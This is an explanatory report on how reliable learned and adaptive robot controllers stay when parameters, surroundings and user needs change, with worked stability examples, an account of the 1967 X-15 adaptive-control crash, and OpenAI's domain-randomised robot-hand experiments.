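# Reliability of Learned Robot Controllers When Parameters, Environments and User Needs Change

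## What a robot controller does and what can change around it

A robot controller is the rule that turns what a robot senses, and what its user wants from it, into commands for its motors. Machine-learning researchers call this rule a policy. Engineers traditionally wrote it by hand, starting from equations for how the machine moves. Increasingly they let a computer derive it from data, for instance from trial and error in simulation or from recordings of a person steering the robot. Both kinds of controller rest on assumptions about the robot, its surroundings and its job, and in ordinary use those assumptions fail. For example, tyres wear down, somebody moves the furniture, or a patient recovers and needs less help. People who build, buy or approve such a machine need to know how reliable a controller that learns or adapts remains after such changes, and how much anyone can show about its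 safety beforehand.

### The feedback loop

A small wheeled robot that carries meals along a hospital corridor repeats the same cycle many times a second. Its sensors measure where it is and how fast it is moving. The controller compares this with where the robot should be and computes a command, such as a torque for each wheel. The robot moves a little, and the sensors measure again. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the result of each command affects the next one. The loop corrects errors that nobody predicted. If the floor slopes upwards, the robot falls behind, the measured gap grows, and the controller sends a stronger command, even though its program contains no rule for slopes.

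In symbols, one turn of the loop is

x[k+1] = f(x[k], u[k], w[k]; θ)

where k counts the steps. The state x[k] is the list of numbers that describes the robot at step k, here its position, heading and speed. The command is u[k]. The disturbance w[k] is anything that pushes the robot without coming from its own motors. The parameters θ are physical quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength, and f stands for the equations of motion, which combine all of these into the next state x[k+1].

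The controller usually has no direct access to the state. It works from a measurement y[k], which depends on the state and on sensor noise, and from a reference r[k], the target set by the user. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial survey by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), sets up the problem in nearly the same way but adds an objective, which scores how well the robot does its task, and constraints, which are limits on the state and the command. Its equation of motion has no θ, a letter the survey uses elsewhere for the weights, which are the numbers inside a learned controller. In this report, a parameter is a property of the machine itself that one could in principle measure with a scale or a force gauge.

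### What can change

The parameters can change. For example, a delivery robot has more mass when it leaves with a full crate than when it returns empty. Engineers call it parametric uncertainty when they know the form of f but are unsure of the values in θ or expect them to drift. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), gives the unknown mass distribution of a payload as its opening example.

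Disturbances pass more quickly. A gust pushes a delivery drone sideways for a second or two but doesn't change the drone itself.

The surroundings can also change in ways that affect the sensor readings but not the mechanics. A vacuum robot that navigates by camera may have mapped the living room in daylight, but its camera images differ in the evening under a lamp. In the notation, this change enters through y. The controller now receives inputs unlike those its designers used to build or train it, which statisticians call a distribution shift.

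Unmodelled dynamics are behaviour of the real machine that f leaves out. Suppose the equations for a kitchen robot's arm treat it as rigid. When the arm lifts a full pot it flexes, and the pot sways after the motors have stopped. A better value for the arm's mass does not help, because no value of the mass makes a rigid arm bend. Knowing the correct θ would remove parametric uncertainty but leave the unmodelled dynamics. Which kind of uncertainty the engineers face depends on what they include in the equations. Once they add a stiffness, its unknown value is one more uncertain parameter. They can also leave f unchanged and count its errors as part of w, as Schoellig and colleagues do when they analyse stability, but then they need a bound on those errors or a probability distribution for them.

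Finally, the user's requirements can change while every physical quantity stays the same. For example, the owners of a robot mower might have a child and now want the mower to keep well away from anyone on the lawn, even if mowing takes twice as long. This requirement can be expressed as a new target, objective or limit. If the objective only penalizes coming close to people, the mower may still do so where the grass is long enough to outweigh the penalty.

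### Ways of coping

A robust controller is fixed and is designed to work for every parameter value in a stated range. Brunke and colleagues point out that designing for the worst case usually gives poor performance in all the other cases. An adaptive controller changes its own settings during operation in response to what it measures, as an autopilot might to allow for the weight of fuel already burnt. According to the same review, adaptive control is "typically limited to parametric uncertainties", it tends to fit the latest observations too closely, and its estimates may not converge to the true values.

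A different approach, domain randomisation, trains one policy in simulation over thousands of random variations of mass, friction and appearance, in the hope that real conditions fall somewhere among them. Schoellig and colleagues note that designers find it hard to predict how much this reduces task performance. Engineers can also put a safety filter around any of these controllers. The filter checks each command and alters any that could lead to an unsafe state.

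"Learned" refers to how the controller's rule was obtained. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries out commands, receives a score, and adjusts the weights of a neural network to raise the score. It may need no equations of motion, which is a large advantage for a walking robot or a robotic hand with many joints. But control engineers derive their guarantees from those equations. In their comparison of method families, Schoellig and colleagues describe the guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which never builds a model of the robot's motion, as "none intrinsic". Families that make more assumptions can offer stronger guarantees. For example, if designers can assume that the motion is linear and can bound the error in their learned model of it, they can prove that the robot stays stable.

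The proof can then be relied on only if the assumption is right. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns the height of bumpy ground from scattered measurements, with none from a stretch in the middle. With the right assumption about the shape of the bumps, the model predicts the missing stretch well, but with a wrong one, its predictions can be off and its stated error margins too narrow to reveal the error. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) argue that the performance of learned systems in general degrades rapidly outside the conditions of the experiments. They also say to expect some mismatch between training and use in any physical machine, if only from sensor noise, production tolerances and recalibration.

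When the learning happens also matters. In offline learning, engineers collect data, train the controller, test it and then freeze it before use, so the robot runs the controller they tested. In online learning, the controller or its model keeps changing during use as new data arrive. This suits a robot whose world changes, but the controller running in the third month is no longer the one that passed the test. Brunke and colleagues also count updates made between trials as offline learning. These updates change the controller only while the robot stands still and someone could check it. Schoellig and colleagues list continual learning under changing dynamics, environments and objectives among the open problems. A solution would have to keep its guarantees, run within the robot's limits of memory and computing time, and avoid losing old skills as it learns new ones.

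### A small example with a hidden delay

The difference between an uncertain parameter and a missing piece of physics shows up in an example small enough to work by hand. Let x be a robot's deviation from where it should be, and let it change over time as

x′ = a·x + u

where x′ is the rate of change of x. If a is positive, a deviation feeds on itself, like the lean of a broom balanced on a palm. If a is negative it dies away unaided. The engineers know only that a lies between −1 and 2 (per second). They choose the simplest possible controller, u = −k·x, which pushes back in proportion to the deviation. The number k is now the gain, the strength of the push, and no longer a step count.

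Putting the command into the equation gives x′ = (a − k)·x, whose solution is x(t) = x(0)·e^((a−k)t). The deviation shrinks exactly when k is greater than a. The worst case is a = 2, so any fixed gain above 2 is stable for every a in the range. This is a simple example of a robust controller with a complete proof, but the proof covers only the stated range. With k = 2.5, for example, if a drifts to 3, the deviation doubles about every 1.4 seconds.

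So far, a larger gain k looks strictly better. At a = 2, a gain of 3 halves the deviation every 0.7 seconds, while a gain of 12 halves it every 0.07 seconds and also leaves more margin against drift. An engineer who trusted the equation would set k as high as the motors allow.

Now suppose that sensing and computing take 0.1 seconds, which the equation left out. The command responds to where the robot was a moment ago, and the true behaviour is

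x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − 0.1)

With a strong gain the robot is still pushing left when it has already crossed to the left of its target. At the edge of stability the deviation swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. Writing τ for the delay and inserting a steady swing of frequency ω gives two conditions, cos(ωτ) = a/k and ω = k·sin(ωτ). Together they yield the longest delay that a gain k can tolerate:

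τ = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

*A Study on Accelerating Average Consensus Algorithms Using Delayed Feedback* (Moradian and Kia, 2019) gives this as an exact limit, with the system stable below it and unstable above it. For a = 2 and k = 14.46, the numerator is 1.432 and the denominator is 14.32, so the limit is 0.100 seconds. The gain can therefore be no higher than about 14.5. The maximum is a little higher for the other values of a (15.7 at a = 0 and 16.4 at a = −1), so a gain between 2 and about 14.4 is within the limits for the whole range. A gain of 20, which looked excellent on paper, now makes the robot swing ever more widely for every a in the range.

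The same formula shows how quickly the room for choice closes as the delay grows:

| Delay (seconds) | Gains that are stable for every a from −1 to 2 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | any above 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 to 14.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 to 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 2 to 2.8 |
| 0.5 or more | none |

The last row illustrates a general result. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) proves that no gain stabilizes an unstable system of this form once the delay reaches 1/a, which is half a second when a = 2. A cautious designer would lower the gain long before the delay reached that limit. *The role of communication delays* (2025) computes the best gain for a related class of systems and shows that it falls as the delay grows, whereas without delay it rises without limit as the penalty on control effort shrinks.

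Analysing *a*, however carefully, would not have revealed the upper limit on *k*. In the equation without delay, *x* can grow or shrink but never cross zero, so no value of *a* makes it oscillate. An adaptive controller that raised *k* whenever *x* was slow to settle would push *k* towards the limit, and nothing in its equations would stop it.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how often a robot does its task under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not the task succeeds. A meal robot that stops at a wet floor and waits for a nurse has failed to deliver the meal on time, but nobody is hurt. A robot that always delivers on time by taking corners at full speed is reliable but unsafe, because it could hit someone stepping out of a doorway, and its delivery record would not show that risk.

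Schoellig and colleagues include a simulated example of this trade-off. A car has to reach a target across bumpy ground without exceeding a speed limit, using a model of the ground learned from incomplete measurements. When the controller relied only on the model's best estimate, the car broke the limit. Keeping a margin of two standard deviations below the limit reduced the violations but worsened the task score. Adding measurements from the unmapped stretch then recovered some of the lost performance, with no violations.

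Stability, which the worked example covered, is a separate property. With a = 2, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a gain of 12, the deviation dies away, but x first swings past zero in both directions. If there is a wall just beyond the target, this provably stable controller drives the robot into it. Schoellig and colleagues add that obeying a limit at the current moment is not enough either, because the robot can already be moving too fast to stay within it.

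Claims of safety also differ in strength. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that the robot is certain to satisfy at every step, constraints that it satisfies with a stated probability, and constraints that the designers only encourage by penalizing violations. They place most of the reinforcement-learning work they review in the weakest class. Even a certain guarantee covers only the limits that someone specified, so a proof that the robot obeys a speed limit does not show that it will not spill a hot drink.

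Ullrich and colleagues define AI safety more broadly, to include a system functioning as intended throughout its life, which makes reliability part of safety. That definition fits an aircraft's flight controls, where losing the function is itself the hazard. For the meal robot, it obscures a useful distinction between safety and reliability, because stopping is often the safest thing the robot can do but always means failing to do its task.

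## The X-15 crash of 1967 and the limits of adaptive control

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US military flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and after a powered climb the pilot glided back to a landing in California, usually about twelve minutes later. Two of the three aircraft had conventional fixed-gain controllers, and the third had Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive controller that adjusted its own gains. On 15 November 1967 the third aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only flight accident in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew. It is the best-documented early loss of a machine with an adaptive controller, but engineers still disagree about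 how much the controller's adaptation contributed to the crash.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

In the atmosphere, the X-15 steered mainly with its tail surfaces. Their effect depends on dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, which ranged from almost nothing at the top of a flight to about 90 kilopascals lower down. A gain low enough to avoid oscillation in dense air is therefore far too weak in thin air. Engineers can store a table of gains for different speeds and altitudes, but this requires accurate aerodynamic data and air sensors. The MH-96 needed neither, because it kept searching for the highest gain the aircraft would tolerate at that moment.

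NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the loop. When the pilot moved the stick, a circuit called the model turned the movement into a desired rate of rotation, smoothed with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. Gyroscopes measured the actual rate. The controller multiplied the difference by its gain and sent the result to the tail. A second circuit, the gain changer, filtered this command to pick out oscillation at the frequency where the loop would first become unstable. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), reconstruct its calculation as

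gain error = |filtered command| − set point

A positive result lowered the gain and a negative one raised it, so the gain tended towards its critical value, at which the tail makes a small, self-sustaining oscillation called a limit cycle. In the earlier example with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a = 2, the highest stable gain was about 14.5. An MH-96 on that robot would have reached this value by raising the gain k until the robot began to oscillate.

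Pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft about equally in dense air, where both damped oscillations well enough. In thin air and during re-entry, the high gain of the adaptive MH-96 system removed most of the swaying before the deceleration built up, whereas in the fixed-gain aircraft the swaying often lasted into a phase when a badly timed correction could make it worse. A pilot's assessment appended to NASA's report calls the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" in these two regimes. Part of this advantage came from features unrelated to adaptation, such as automatic attitude hold and a single stick for both the tail and the small rockets that turned the aircraft in near-vacuum. However, Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, saw no substantial improvement in handling overall.

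The search for the critical gain could also leave the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements contain some oscillation in the filter's frequency band, so they lowered the gain even when nothing was unstable. During descent, the gain stayed too high. It had climbed to its maximum in thin air, and slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the oscillation that should have brought it down as the air thickened.

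Saturation was more dangerous. The tail surfaces could turn at no more than 26 degrees per second. They lagged when the controller commanded faster motion, and such a lag destabilizes a control loop much as a delay does. Large commands also drove the electronics to their limits, which masked the oscillation that the gain changer was meant to detect, so the gain rose further. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the tail controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch commands had used up all its available movement.

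The engineers had also fitted a deep notch filter, which removes a narrow band of frequencies, to stop the controller from exciting vibrations in the tail structure. The filter added more lag, enough to cause limit cycles, and NASA's engineers reached an acceptable compromise only by lowering the whole range of permitted gains.

### The flight of 15 November

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline that begins with a normal launch at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip pod began to arc. This disturbed the aircraft's electrical system until 10:33:53 and made the telemetry erratic. Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, he exceeded the specified bank angles, and the nose began to drift slowly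 to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, which suppress swaying.

Ground controllers kept telling Adams that he looked good. Near the top of the arc, at roughly 260,000 feet, he switched to direct control of the small rockets with the left-hand stick. He apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96, which the procedure required him to do. His main attitude display had two modes, and his corrections fitted the one he had switched off. At 10:33:39 he called the controls "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

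The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30 after three turns, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle that drove the tail surfaces back and forth across their full range at their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to structural loads from this oscillation, and they think disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. But they say the accident happened because managers had not required environmental tests of the experimental equipment, and because neither the aircraft's design nor the ground controllers alerted Adams to possible false data and control problems. The original investigation also counted vertigo as a contributing factor, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues consider this speculation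 and find no evidence that disorientation impaired Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

### The dispute over the controller's part

Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. With that one assumption, the simulated aircraft's heading drifted to about 15 degrees and paused there, as the real one's reportedly had. The simulated aircraft then left its planned path and went into a spin. The adaptive gains also showed limit-cycle behaviour. Dydek and colleagues concluded that these gains were inadequate once the aircraft differed so much from the design model. Their own modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight with the same fault.

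The resemblance is good, but Dydek and colleagues assumed the 80% figure, and it doesn't match what NASA's engineers described. Thompson and Welsh say that the disturbance mainly affected the gain changer, frequently driving the gains below the critical level and slowing their return. The arcing also stopped 44 seconds before the fatal oscillation began, whereas the simulated fault stays in place. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, so it never reached the dive in which the real one broke up. The actuator model that Dydek and colleagues describe limits how far a surface can turn but not how fast.

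They relied on a reconstruction of the flight from the radio transcript and state that recorded flight data from the crash was not available. But Thompson and Welsh had published traces from that flight in 1970, including altitude, attitude, the position of one tail servo and the adaptive pitch gain. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek and colleagues put the claim more cautiously, asking how the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led to" the instability.

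In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the adaptive system, and reported new conclusions about why the controller did not work properly. They examined how failures of electrical power, flight controls and instruments affected the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. In a 1971 report, NASA engineers had already attributed the flight's last seconds to saturation. Just after the aircraft recovered from the spin, saturation in one axis left no control in the other, and it kept swinging until the forces exceeded what its structure could bear.

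NASA's engineers have the better evidence about the final oscillation. Their account starts from what the aircraft did and allows for the fact that the tail was moving at its rate limit. But it doesn't rule out the adaptive design as a contributing cause. A fixed controller with an equally high gain might have saturated the tail in the same way, but on the X-15 the MH-96 set the gain. Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor, along with an adaptive gain design that let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control.

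Both groups also had a stake in the answer. Dydek and colleagues were presenting a rival controller, and their claim that it would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely goes far beyond their simulation of one assumed fault. Orr is a flight control specialist for NASA's Space Launch System, according to the announcement of Orr's lecture *NASA's First Hypersonic Research Aircraft*. That rocket's adaptive controller borrows concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

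### A proof for a controller that adapts

Neither the MH-96 nor the best-known adaptive method of its time, the MIT rule of 1958, had a mathematical proof of stability. The MIT rule adjusts a controller's setting in whichever direction reduces the current error. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that this rule could become unstable, especially with enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. From the 1960s, researchers turned to Lyapunov's method. They looked for a single quantity, comparable to energy, that measures how far the system is from where it should be, and chose the adaptive law so that this quantity could never rise.

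The small robot of the first worked example is enough to show the idea. Its deviation follows x′ = a·x + u, with u = −k·x. This time the engineers have no range for a, and the controller adjusts its own gain by

k′ = γ·x²

where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. As long as there is a deviation, the gain rises. For the proof, pick any fixed number k* greater than a. The controller never needs to know it. Define

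V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

The rate of change of V is x·x′ + (k − k*)·k′/γ. Substituting the two equations gives

V′ = (a − k)·x² + (k − k*)·x² = −(k* − a)·x²

which is never positive. Since V cannot rise, neither x nor k can grow without limit. Adding up V′ over time shows that the integral of x² is also finite, at most V(0)/(k* − a). Because x changes at a limited speed, this is possible only if x goes to zero.

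With a = 2, γ = 1, an initial gain of 0 and an initial deviation of 1, the deviation first grows to 2.24, because the gain is still too low. Then it dies away, and the gain settles at 4.24. The final value follows from

k(∞) = a + √((a − k(0))² + γ·x(0)²)

so it depends on where the robot started as well as on a. The controller has stabilized the robot without learning the parameter.

### Noise, delay and the debate of the 1980s

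If the sensor adds noise n, the controller works with y = x + n and the adaptive law becomes k′ = γ·y². Squared errors are never negative, so they don't cancel out over time, and the gain rises even when the robot is exactly on target. If the noise is fast and has a standard deviation of 0.05, the gain then rises by about 0.0025 per second. At that rate, it would take roughly 68 minutes to go from 4.24 to 14.5, the limit set by a delay of 0.1 seconds. Beyond that limit, the robot swings ever more widely, which raises the gain faster still. The MH-96 could lower its gain when it detected oscillation, but this law can only raise it. The proof is correct for its equations, which include neither noise nor delay.

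Rohrs and colleagues brought this kind of objection against the adaptive laws of their day in 1982. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite their work for the finding that neither gradient rules nor laws with Lyapunov proofs were robust to bounded disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. In Rohrs's example, the designer assumes a machine that obeys x′ = −x + 2u. In the real machine the command first passes through a fast component that the designer has left out:

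x′ = −x + 2v, v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u

With ordinary feedback u = −k·x, the assumed machine is stable for every positive gain, but the real one becomes unstable above a gain of about 17, where it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second (2.6 times a second). In simulations with a constant command, a small persistent disturbance made the adaptive gains drift until the system became unstable.

One response was to keep the adaptive laws and demand richer commands. Suppose a controller estimates a, using the gap between the measured and predicted values of x′. If â is the estimate, this gap equals (a − â)·x, and a simple law is

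â′ = γ·x²·(a − â)

The estimation error then shrinks only while x differs from zero. A condition called persistent excitation ensures that the error keeps shrinking over time. It requires that, for some window length T and some positive number α, the integral of x² over every window of length T be at least α. The error then shrinks in each window to at most e^(−γα) times its size at the start of that window, and this convergence gives the system some tolerance of small disturbances.

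When several parameters are unknown, the signals must also vary in enough independent ways. For example, measurements from a delivery robot rolling at constant speed can show the sum of its rolling friction and air drag, but not how much each contributes. Good control tends to remove this variation because it holds the signals steady. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a controller facing uncertainty must probe to learn and be cautious to stay stable. The MH-96's small limit cycle was a probe of this kind, though NASA found that the gain was away from its critical value most of the time.

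Other researchers changed the adaptive law itself. In the noisy example, a dead zone would stop adaptation whenever |y| is below, say, 0.2, which would halt nearly all of the drift but allow deviations of that size. Leakage adds a term that constantly pulls the gain down, as in k′ = γ·y² − 0.01·k. With noise alone, the gain then falls towards 0.25, far below the 2 that the robot needs, so the deviation grows large again after each quiet period.

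Limiting the gain avoids that problem. Dydek and colleagues do this in their redesigned controller, where an extra term acts once the adaptive settings reach a known maximum size. For the small robot, a limit of 10 would keep the gain safely below 14.5. But the engineers must know the delay and the largest possible value of a to choose that limit, and with those two figures they could have used a fixed gain of 10 instead.

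## OpenAI's robot hand and training in randomised simulation

Engineers could choose a gain for the small robot by hand because they had to consider only two numbers, a and the delay. A robot hand that turns a block in its fingers is much harder to analyse, because the equations of motion change whenever a finger touches or releases the block, and friction, slack and motor strength are all uncertain. In 2018 and 2019 the AI company OpenAI dealt with this by using domain randomisation to train policies in simulation, then ran them on a real hand without further training.

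### Training on many simulated hands

OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered hand with tendon-driven joints. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) had it turn a block to one random target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. About twelve times a second, the policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block and chose how far to move each joint. It did not use the hand's touch sensors, because their readings would have been hard to simulate.

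The program drew new parameter values at the start of every simulated attempt. Masses ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal value, and joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times. Friction varied by 30% either way and the size of the block by 5%. Motor strength and gravity varied too. The program also roughly imitated effects that the simulator lacked, such as slack in the motors, delayed commands and small random pushes on the block. A second network estimated the block's position from three cameras, and the program varied the lighting, camera positions, colours and textures during its training.

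The policy earned points for turning the block towards the target and a bonus of 5 for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping it. Reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to maximize

J(π) = E[R(π, θ)], with θ drawn from P

Here R(π, θ) is the expected total score of policy π on a hand with parameters θ, P is the distribution the engineers chose for the random draws, and E is the average over those draws. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience without random variation (1.5 hours on OpenAI's computers) and about 100 years with it (50 hours).

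The policy trained with all the variations reached a median of 13 targets in a row over ten trials on the real hand, compared with 50 in simulation. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained policies with some or all of the variations left out and alternated between them on the same hand. The median was 2 without varied physics, 2 without the added delays, slack and pushes, and 0 without any variation. They also tried a ball but never got more than a few rotations in a row. This may be because they had not varied the parameters for rolling, or because a ball is more sensitive to details that the simulator left out, such as screw holes in the hand.

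### Ranges that widen during training

The engineers had tuned the 2018 ranges by hand over several months. In the next project, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomisation, which sets the ranges during training. Every parameter starts at a single value, measured on the real hand where possible. The program then repeats these steps:

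1. It picks one parameter and one end of its current range, holds the parameter at that end, and draws all the others at random.
2. It runs the policy and records how many targets it reaches, up to a maximum of 50.
3. After 240 such runs, it averages the results. If the average is 20 or more, it moves that end of the range outwards by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the end back inwards.

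By the end of training for the Rubik's cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², the cube's width from 49 to 66 millimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

When Akkaya and colleagues retested the 2018 policy on the old block task, its median score fell from 13 to 2. By then they had extended the rubber on the robot hand's fingertips, rerouted cables and changed parts of the tendon system. They suspect that changes to the hand and the simulation explain the drop, but later changes to the simulation cannot affect an already trained policy running on a real hand, which leaves the hardware changes or chance. A new policy trained with the 2018 ranges did no better, with a median of 1. One trained for the same time with ranges set automatically reached 11.5, and another trained this way for much longer reached 42.

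The procedure sets a modest standard, an average of 20 targets out of 50, and its runs rarely combine several extremes, such as a heavy cube, slippery fingers and a long delay. It also cannot vary effects that the simulator doesn't contain, so Akkaya and colleagues used a second network with random weights to disturb the policy's commands and push on the parts of the cube.

### Results with the Rubik's cube

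Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to carry out the moves. A move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top. All trials used the same randomly chosen scramble of 43 moves. It included 26 quarter turns, the most that any cube position can require. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as difficult as solving it and easier to set up. "Half" in the table means 22 moves, enough to solve a cube that is 15 quarter turns from solved.

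| Ranges used in training | How the policy sensed the angles of the faces | Average moves | Half | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set by hand, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, months, widest | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
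| Automatic, months, widest | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The best policy completed the hardest kind of scramble in two trials out of ten, and only with a cube that transmitted its own state. With so few trials, a 95% confidence interval for this 20% success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Individual moves were much more reliable. If moves fail independently, a 20% chance of completing all 43 corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per move.

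Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several turns and flips in every case, but the researchers did not count successes, so the loss of reliability is unknown. OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), presents the giraffe as an example of a situation the system never saw in training. Training did not include a giraffe, but it did include random forces on every piece of the cube, so the tied fingers were probably a harder test.

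### What the network remembers

OpenAI's policy has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step of a trial. Its weights stay fixed on the real hand, but its behaviour can still change as the memory changes. Some walking robots use a separate network to estimate current conditions. OpenAI did not explicitly train its policy to estimate them, but several tests suggest that it learned to do so.

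Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a second program to predict the block's size from the policy's memory. After the hand had handled the block for five seconds, the program correctly predicted in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. With the Rubik's cube, accuracy started near 50%, the level of guessing, and rose above 80% for size but only to between 50% and 60% for mass. The size estimates were also coarse. When Akkaya and colleagues divided the range of sizes into eight equal parts, predictions from the memory narrowed the size to the equivalent of about four parts.

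A program can read the cube's size from the policy's memory, but this doesn't prove that the policy uses it. Simulated trials in which the memory was wiped provide better evidence. The first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than the 4 seconds the policy eventually settled on, and wiping the memory after the tenth flip temporarily slowed the policy again. Redrawing all the physical parameters at that point also slowed it and caused more failures than wiping the memory did, presumably because the policy kept acting on outdated information. When a joint stopped working mid-trial, failures rose sharply and then declined, but the policy never did as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start.

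These experiments took place in simulation. The main evidence from the real hand is that policies without memory reached medians of 3 and 3.5 block rotations in a row, compared with a median of 13 with memory. Andrychowicz and colleagues collected these results at different times on a hand that often broke and needed repairs, so the hardware may explain part of the gap.

Akkaya and colleagues also had the impression that the real hand dropped the cube more often at the start of a trial and after it had been stuck on one face for a while. They suggest that the network's memory did not yet contain the cube's properties at the start, and had lost them after the cube had hardly moved for a while. If so, the network needs persistent excitation, as the adaptive laws of the 1980s did.

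### What an average conceals

The objective J measures average performance over the random draws, so a policy can score well and still fail nearly always under some conditions. Suppose a robot hand puts away plates, and the plates are dry in 95% of the training draws and greasy in the rest. Policy A succeeds 99% of the time on dry plates and 20% of the time on greasy ones, while policy B succeeds 93% of the time on both. Policy A has the higher average success rate, at about 95%.

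A: 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9505

B: 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.93 = 0.93

Training selects A. Out of 1,000 plates, A drops about 50 and B drops 70, so A is the right choice if every dropped plate matters equally and the robot's kitchen resembles those sampled in training. But 40 of A's 50 failures involve greasy plates. B drops fewer plates on average once greasy plates make up more than about 7.6% of the total, and A would be nearly useless in a restaurant where most plates arrive greasy.

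The engineers choose P, and it need not match any real kitchen. Automatic domain randomisation makes this problem worse in one respect, because it widens a range when the policy performs well, regardless of how often such conditions occur in use.

Worst-case training replaces the average with the lowest score over all the parameter values in the range:

maximize over π: min over θ of R(π, θ)

Worst-case training picks B, since B's worst result is 93% and A's is 20%. If the training mix was right, B drops about 20 more plates per thousand than A. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) shows the same caution in the example of a drone that could take a short route past obstacles in light wind. A policy that has to be safe in any wind may take the long route every day. Worst-case training also depends heavily on the limits of the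 range. If the range includes a plate so slippery that no policy can hold it, every policy has a worst score of zero and the objective no longer distinguishes between them.

A compromise is to maximize the average over only the worst draws. A averages 91% over the worst half, which is still lower than B's average, but 94% over the worst 80%, which is higher than B's.

OpenAI's experience is also evidence against training only for the worst case. Akkaya and colleagues tried training policies against a second network that learned to disturb them as much as possible. These policies performed worse in a different simulation than policies disturbed by networks with random weights. Akkaya and colleagues think that variety helped more than the strength of the opposing network.

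A policy with memory can partly avoid the choice between A and B, because it can grip more firmly once it has recognized that a plate is greasy. But OpenAI's policy had to handle a cube for several seconds to identify its size, and a robot may drop a greasy plate in that time.

### Bounds for conditions nobody has tested

Neither objective gives a success rate for a plate, hand or wind that the policy has not encountered. Schnitzer and colleagues derive one from a sample of environments. They train the policy on half of the sample and test it on the other half.

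Suppose first that engineers can measure the policy's success rate exactly in each of N test environments, and that the lowest rate they find is m. They want to know how likely a new environment is to fall below m. For this risk to exceed some value ε, all N test environments must have come from the better part of the distribution, with none from the worst fraction ε. The probability of that is at most

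(1 − ε)^N

With N = 300, this equals 1% when ε is about 1.5%. The engineers can therefore be 99% confident that at most about 1.5% of new environments will produce a worse result than the worst of the 300. Lowering this limit to 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 4,600 test environments.

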